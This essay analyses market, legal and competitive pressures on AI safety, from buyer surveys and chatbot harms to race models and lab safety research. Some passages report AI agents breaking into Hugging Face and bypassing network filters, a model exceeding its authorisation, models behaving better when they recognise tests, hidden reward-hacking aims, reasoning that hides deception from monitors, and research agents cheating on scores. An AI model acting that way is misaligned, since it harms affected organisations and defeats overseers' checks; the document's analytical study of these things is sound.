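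Safety may not explain Anthropic's growth, and surveys of buyers mostly point to other reasons. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed business buyers in 2024, and Willison (2024) quotes an extract from the results on his blog. Organisations moving to a new model most often gave "security and safety" as a reason (46 percent), just ahead of price (44 percent) and performance (42 percent). But that category covers both the protection of a company's data and the behaviour of the model, so a buyer could choose it while caring only about data leaks. The extract also links the doubling of Anthropic's share, from 12 to 24 percent, to firms that switched once its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become the best model available.

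A year later Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and concluded that performance drives their choices. Only 11 percent had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the supplier they already used. Customers who rarely leave put little pressure on a careless developer. Dataiku, a software vendor, reports that 55 percent of chief information officers have switched models at least once, but that figure covers a longer period and may include moves between one supplier's models. Those buyers gave cost as their main reason for switching.

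*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. It found that 44 percent of the companies used Anthropic's models in their live products and operations. For software development and data analysis, where Anthropic led, the executives attributed their choice to rapid gains in capability. Neither survey drew a random sample, and both firms have money at stake. But their financial interests are opposed, and both surveys found that capability decides which models companies choose.

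Amodei doesn't consistently describe safety as a commercial advantage. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made things harder. If all of that work paid for itself through sales, it would relieve the pressure.

Business buyers may still care about safety. A model that invents fewer facts performs better, so buyers who name "performance" as a criterion are partly choosing for safety. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65 percent of companies preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, and gave trust as one of their reasons. The research firm Futurum found that data handling and privacy controls ranked second among buyers' criteria, at 51 percent, ahead of price at 45 percent. Buyers may also rule out suppliers they consider unsafe, then choose among the rest on other grounds.

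Airlines, for example, learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, and by the 1930s they were avoiding even pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work (Fortune, 2026). Passengers care about crashing, but they assume that any airline selling tickets is safe enough. This kind of demand supports a minimum standard but gives a company little reward for exceeding it, and it depends on someone making sure that the assumption is true.

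Researchers have studied consumers through experiments as well as surveys, though most of this work concerns privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose repeatedly between two imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how they handled data. The choices implied that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations ($15.24 for highly sensitive tasks), $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. These sums are large compared with the usual $20 subscription, but nobody in the experiment had to pay them. Only 18 percent of the users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations.

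The feature customers value most, a guarantee against human review of their conversations, can conflict with safety. Developers use human reviewers to investigate conversations that their filters flag, for example when someone seems to be planning an attack. A company that sold a complete guarantee would lose one of its ways of catching misuse.

Zou also asked which assistants people trusted. Among those who ranked both, 59 percent put Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of all users and Claude for 7 percent. Trust alone seems to sway few people's choice of assistant. Similarly, *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, found that each extra point of perceived benefit went with a rise of about half a point in people's intention to use such a chatbot, while each extra point of perceived risk went with a fall of only 0.14. These are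 correlations, but a developer choosing where to spend its next million would see them as a reason to make its product more useful rather than to reassure users.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports the most encouraging experimental result for the market. Participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI service would not leak their data. On average they bid close to what the protection was worth, and the people who chose to use the service bid more than theory predicted. This suggests that consumers will pay for safety when someone can prove it to them. However, no real certificate can guarantee that a leak will never happen, as this label did. The experiment supports Verdon's expectation that customers will want proof, but does not show whether anyone can supply it.

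### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Users' approval can also reward faults such as flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. Users posted examples, including one in which it congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

A few days later, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. The New York Times later reported that people given this version were also more likely to come back the next day. The training method was similar to the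 one that had made InstructGPT more truthful, but it gave more weight to ordinary users' reactions.

The withdrawal came four months before the first known lawsuit blaming ChatGPT for a death, so public ridicule was enough to make OpenAI act without a court. Of the cases here, this one best supports the view that a company will fix what embarrasses it in front of customers. But customers still wanted the milder flattery of the ordinary GPT-4o, a demand Mowshowitz had noticed. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, brought it back for paying subscribers within days, and the following week made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

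OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers came after a lawsuit. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods. OpenAI published its plans for better crisis protection the same day, announced parental controls a week later and launched them on 29 September. Between the announcement and the launch, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and Raine's father testified in the Senate. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death, arguing that Raine had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after seven more lawsuits, when it said only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model on a given day.

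The best evidence that users want less flattery than people fear comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, many of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was inclined to do. For a version told to be more flattering, the gap was 59 points. Participants rated the more flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again, though this last result was statistically weak.

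The two researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time. This counts against the idea that competition makes every model flatter users more. But they caution that users may like roughly the amount of flattery they already get, which is quite a lot. Their participants were also working through set problems, and people who turn to a chatbot for comfort may want something different from it.

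### Character.AI

Character.AI sells comfort and company more directly. Its users talk to invented characters, often for hours, and the product was popular with teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of these characters.

His mother sued Character.AI on 22 October 2024. The same day, the company listed new protections for minors, along with a recently added pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. Two families in Texas sued on 9 December. On 12 December, the company announced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers and promised parental controls, and the Texas attorney general announced an investigation. The company said it had been working on the teenage model for about a month, so the first lawsuit may have prompted that work, but the second cannot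 have.

Teenagers could still hold open-ended conversations with the characters for most of another year. In May 2025 a federal judge let the Florida case go ahead. The Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry in September, California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and on 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban such companions for minors. Character.AI announced the next day that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' cases.

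Dates alone can't prove that lawsuits caused the safeguards, because each suit also brought a wave of press coverage. But the company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the ban. The demand certainly did not come from its teenage users, to whom it apologised for taking away a feature they valued. By the company's own count, under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so the ban probably cost it less than the lawsuits could have.

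### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its replies publicly on the social network X. People had used it to undress women in photographs as early as May 2025, and the practice surged in the last days of December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI sent an automatic reply to press enquiries that read "Legacy Media Lies".

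Officials reacted before X did. India's government sent X a formal notice on 2 January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom contacted it on 5 January, and the European Commission ordered it on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. This made abuse easier to trace, since subscribers give their payment details, but the British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

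Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. Within hours, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. Reporters found that the separate Grok app could still do this for a while afterwards. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a target of the images, sued xAI on 15 January, after both restrictions were in place.

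Officials' threats therefore had more effect here than the courts, and customer spending did not help the victims. By contrast, the complaints about the GPT-4o update came from the product's own users, and OpenAI acted in three days. In Tsoy's terms, the seller lost almost nothing from the Grok images until governments raised *b*.

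## Competition between frontier developers

Rivals also influence how careful a developer is. In Tsoy's model, competition made travel agencies that deployed chatbots spend more on safety, because a safer chatbot won customers from other agencies. Frontier developers also compete for customers, but they are racing to be first to build a far more capable system as well. Economists who have modelled that race mostly find that it makes developers less careful. They disagree about whether adding rivals always reduces care further, and about whether firms can restrain themselves.

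### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

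Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

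*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

When the enmity between teams (*e*) and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (*µ*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving *e* removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five. Raising *µ* also lowers the risk, because cutting corners then matters less relative to skill.

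In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about it. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk in the example rises from 50 to 67 percent. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team gives up just enough safety to stay ahead of the second. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it may not when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

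### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

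When more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A lone firm has no one to race against, but a firm with rivals takes some of the prize from them whenever it moves researchers or chips from safety to speed, while everyone shares the added danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average. This sounds irrational, but some invented numbers show how it can happen. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to whichever of two firms builds it first, and that a catastrophe costs each firm 300 whether or not it took part. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one firm develops AGI alone and 30 percent if both race.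 One firm's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival races | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm races | −55 | +20 |
| Firm stays out | −60 | 0 |

If both firms race, each has a 35 percent chance of safely winning 100 and a 30 percent chance of losing 300, for an expected payoff of −55. A firm that drops out expects −60, because its rival carries on and it still faces a 20 percent risk of losing 300. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, although both firms would be better off if neither raced. Even the firm that finishes first has an expected loss of 20, because it has a 70 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 30 percent chance of losing 300.

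Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the UChicago Harris public policy school, explained the reasoning in the school's description of the research (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives spend billions on AI even if they believe their own warnings that it may be catastrophic.

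The result depends on how much the risk falls when one firm leaves. If the risk with only the rival were 18 percent instead of 20, the firm's expected loss from staying out would be 54, and it would leave. Disagreement over whether a worried company should build frontier models at all is often disagreement about the size of this reduction in risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by promising to go slower itself. Firms value speed partly because a competitor might finish first. If a competitor is certain to take longer, a firm can move some of its resources to safety without much reducing its chance of winning. But the promise slows rivals only if they can check it and the firm can't drop it when the race gets close.

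### The number of rivals and the size of the prize

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier come to a different conclusion about the number of firms in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer. A firm that is more careful than that developer lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All firms therefore end up equally reckless, and the firm that cares most about winning determines how reckless they are.

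A firm's benefit from being slightly more reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of firms. This is 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. Risk is highest with two firms, provided the prize is fairly small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, because a small advantage rarely changes who wins when there are more firms. The result is reversed in the later model, which divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. In both models, one developer is safer than two, but it is less clear whether five are more dangerous than four.

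Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why developers race. Each developer bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, which is an externality, and each wants to win commercial leadership. The analysis covers the period from when AI automates the engineering work of building AI to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's analysis, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. If the developers still choose separately but speed no longer helps them win, the period lasts 55 months and the chance is 12 percent.

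The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chooses the strength of the contest so that the model reproduces the speed in that scenario. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't show that the contest is strong in reality. It does show that if developers are racing that fast despite such a risk, the externality alone is too weak to explain their speed. The contest and the externality also reinforce each other, so the share of the extra risk attributed to each depends on which is removed first. The contest accounts for 91 percent if it is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second.

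How hard firms race depends largely on what a head start is worth. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that it is worth little because competition in AI has no finish line, rivals quickly copy what the leader discovers, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep a dominant firm in place. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives reasons to think a head start is valuable: an early leader collects data from its users, can use its best model to help build the next one, and keeps customers who would find it hard to switch.

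Surveys of business buyers give some support to both sides on whether a lead lasts. Few customers changed supplier in a given year, yet Anthropic doubled its share in one year once it had the best model. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent and lengthens the period to 29 months. A weaker prize would therefore reduce the risk considerably without ending the race. Firms also act on what they expect to win, so they can race for a lasting lead even if none is possible.

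### When firms might slow down by themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can speed up or stop at any time, and each can see and respond to what the other does.

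If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm would do better by stopping even if its rival continued.

Restraint is profitable only when the danger is very high. Two evenly matched firms earn more by slowing to the pace of safety knowledge only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster of at least (1 − *g*) × *G*, where *g* is the speed at which safety knowledge advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and *G* is the yearly growth in profits if both firms race. If racing would raise profits by 20 percent a year and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, this threshold is 10 percent a year. At 5 percent, both firms would rather race. Most people would find that risk appalling, but these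 firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its newest system until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from breaking a tacit agreement to hold back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information about rivals makes things worse, because teams choose only once and discovering that a rival is close gives them a reason to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can keep responding, so each knows that the other will soon notice and respond if it speeds up. Their assumption is more realistic, because real developers adjust their plans continually.

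Competition can even make firms release products too late. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can either release a system now or spend more time testing it. If their systems are likely to share the same flaws, each firm can learn from the other's release whether its own system is safe, so each would like the other to go first. When in-house tests are poor, both can end up waiting longer than is good for them jointly. When the tests are good, the firms have less to learn from a rival's release, and the advantage of being first can lead both to release too early. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm, which is more realistic for a flattering chatbot than for a system that has escaped control.

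*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

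The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option just after their opponent had, which suggests that competitors copy each other's caution as well as their recklessness. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a danger they impose on everyone.

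### The race to the top

Anthropic has justified building frontier models partly by the hope that rivals will copy its safety practices. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The idea is that when a leading company adopts a higher standard, its competitors look careless, and their customers, employees and regulators press them to match it. On this view, a safety-minded company needs to be at the frontier because rivals can ignore a company with no competitive product.

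Some safety practices have spread as developers followed their rivals' example. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published its own that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, well before many other frameworks appeared in 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on extra safeguards to keep a new model from helping people make biological weapons, and OpenAI did the same in July. Governments also influenced developers. The British government had asked them to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in 2023, and 16 companies promised governments at the Seoul summit in 2024 that they would write frameworks.

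Companies have held less firmly to promises that could make them fall behind competitors. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. In April OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

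Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped this promise and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

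There is a case for this change. In Polborn's model, a firm that is more careful than its most reckless rival weakens its own position without making anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh also find that the leading firm has reason to stop while the one behind catches up. But in their model, two firms that are level may both stop. If every developer paused only when it had a significant lead, nobody would pause in a close race, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The change also weakens the theory of a race to the top, because the company that was supposed to raise others' standards lowered its own and cited competition as the reason.

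The practices that did spread can still be valuable. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent when every developer raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The developers respond by raising the share they put into making models more capable from 50 to 75 percent. A race to the top in safety practices could therefore prevent a great deal of harm even if the race for capability continues at the same pace or speeds up.

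### The pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face tested both theories. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

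OpenAI then paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, a two-week break it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI shelves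 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. OpenAI went ahead with another model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

These decisions contradict a strict version of the race argument, in which no developer ever slows down alone. But OpenAI had strong reasons to act, because the danger now threatened its own business. Its agents had attacked a well-known company, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations, and businesses are unlikely to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI also paused only after incidents had occurred, and kept for itself the decision about when to resume. That is weaker than the commitment Anthropic had given up in February, which was meant to apply before anything went wrong.

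The pauses also don't show that one firm's restraint slows others. Anthropic acted after its own accidents, and Meta gave its own safety and security concerns as the reason for delaying a model. Gan's analysis suggests that a single firm's restraint may achieve little. When one of *N* firms slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize for leading is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each firm keeps without winning. This is always true with two firms, but the prize must be more than 8 times as large with four firms and more than 15 times with five. When there are many firms, the others still compete with each other, and the slowdown improves their chances of winning, so they may speed up. In Gan's main example, a much larger slowdown by one firm does make rivals slow, but only part of the way.

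### Calls to slow down together

If restraint by one firm achieves little, a common rule is the obvious alternative, and some developers asked for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing AI capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to without waiting for others.

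Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on ways to control the pace of AI development.

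Developers in a race that makes them all worse off would be expected to act this way, supporting a rule for everyone but hesitating to slow down first. They also give up little by supporting a rule that may never be adopted. The one step that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take slows them only slightly, but it could make a later agreement easier to keep, because evaluators inside a company could see whether it was developing faster than it had promised. Rivals would then learn of a breach sooner, which makes restraint more stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This would work only if the evaluators were allowed to report on the pace of development as well as on safety.

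Governments had still not set the common rule when Gan wrote in November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from moving faster.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of these proposals have warned that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run, threaten the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. A licence or a compulsory audit costs a large company a small part of its revenue but might stop a small one from competing. A ban on releasing models openly would remove some competitors.

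Some economic research supports these critics. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out what customers gain, so a cartel would choose the same rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can make a race safer in some circumstances, and big companies could easily use that argument to defend their position. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, for good reason.

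Protecting incumbents from cheap competitors could also make the race worse, because making leadership more profitable gives developers more reason to rush. Open models could have the opposite effect by making it harder to profit from a lead. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. Real open releases are much less complete, since companies publish late and keep some research private. Their findings also reach foreign rivals.

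The best answer to the charge is that a rule isn't bad just because it serves a company's interests. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. In the two-firm example, a ban on racing makes each firm 55 better off and spares everyone else a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

The design of a rule matters more than who asks for it. A limit on how fast the most capable models may advance would mainly restrict the leading developers, while smaller firms could keep building cheaper, less advanced models. A licence required of every developer would burden newcomers most. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest a cautious public competitor, which could encourage private firms to slow down without giving any of them a protected market. If the companies calling for a slower pace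 support only rules that burden their smaller rivals, their critics will have a strong case.

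## Safety work inside large AI companies

Frontier developers employ many of the people who are trying to make AI safe. These researchers work directly with the systems that worry them, but their budgets, publications and sometimes their jobs depend on companies that earn money by releasing those systems quickly.

### What insiders can and cannot do

A safety researcher at a frontier developer can study a model before its release, examine its internal workings and retrain it to see what changes. Outsiders can usually only send questions to the finished product. Developers also see how millions of people use their models, and they can change the product when researchers find a fault. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, has seven experts grade the leading developers. In a survey for the index, OpenAI said it can quickly restore an earlier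 version of a model worldwide. It did this after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

OpenAI's survey answers also describe a fault that an outsider would have struggled to find. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this text for signs of deception. If training rewards or punishes the reasoning itself, a model may learn to write reasoning that only looks innocent. OpenAI had publicly advised against training models this way, but in May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so, to a limited extent, with some models it had already released. It fixed the fault and said it had found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Outsiders can't verify that finding because the evidence is in OpenAI's own training records.

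Safety researchers inside AI companies are less free to publish than those outside. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that a company may hold back safety results because they would help its competitors. In its account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it shares "some" of its findings on possible future risks.

They also have little power to delay a launch. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic wrote in a draft prospectus for investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Developers sometimes accept a delay, as in the pauses of 2026, but usually after an accident.

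### Methods developed inside the companies

Training on human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, grew out of joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2017 their researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip without anyone having written a formula for one.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, replaced some of the human raters with a model. The developer writes a list of principles. The model answers harmful requests and uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its answers, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human rankings of harmlessness. The new models were less evasive than Anthropic's earlier ones and more likely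 to explain why they objected. The method also needed far less human labour. Both improvements made the product better or cheaper, so a company had ordinary business reasons to pay for them.

The commercial case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, is less direct. In March 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the scoring system used in training, and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The sample is very small. The successful teams also combined interpretability tools with searches of the training data, so the result supports the value of access in general more than that of interpretability in particular.

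Anthropic used similar tools before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its researchers found internal patterns that became active when the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. An outsider who saw only the test results would have thought the model slightly safer than it was. More recent work at OpenAI includes interpreting the models that score answers during training and teaching AI agents to report their own misbehaviour.

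Some experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel doubt that developers should rely on such work, arguing that "detection is not prevention". Finding a dangerous tendency doesn't remove it, but a developer that finds one can still hold the model back if its managers are willing.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research themselves. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known faults in other models, including flattery, deception, invented claims and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick known as a jailbreak.

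For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. A monitoring model then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again.

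The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method had covered:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that resisted 60 percent of jailbreaks before training and 80 percent afterwards would score 0.5. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which rewards improvement on every test. For example, two scores of 0.5 give a mean of 0.5, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3.

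For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's behaviour on a further test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly persisted in longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the fault. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but did not check other abilities.

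Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in safety research to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method for each fault beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the people earned $150.

The comparison heavily favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents could revise their methods repeatedly. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. A more informative result is that agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance on problems of this type.

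These were problems that a test can score. When nobody has yet noticed a fault or built a test for it, the agents have no score to improve, and faults that appear only after days of independent work would take much longer to study. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. They warn that an agent that tries harder to score well could be harder to catch.

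A university could have done most of this research. The faulty models were small ones that anybody can download, and running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960 in AI fees, plus chip rental. Inside access was essential only for the last experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early, unreleased version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. But Sonnet had been working to raise the model's score on that audit, so the small gap doesn't mean that it nearly matched Anthropic's training overall.

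### Staff, computing power and papers

The companies publish little about what they spend on safety, so outsiders have had to estimate it. In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), reprinted by Mint, reported a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3 percent of their more than 11,000 employees.

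Glass.ai counted safety staff by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It included temporary fellows, people with vague job titles and participants in schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws, but it probably missed some staff whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own figures, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so a count of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the number of people reducing risk.

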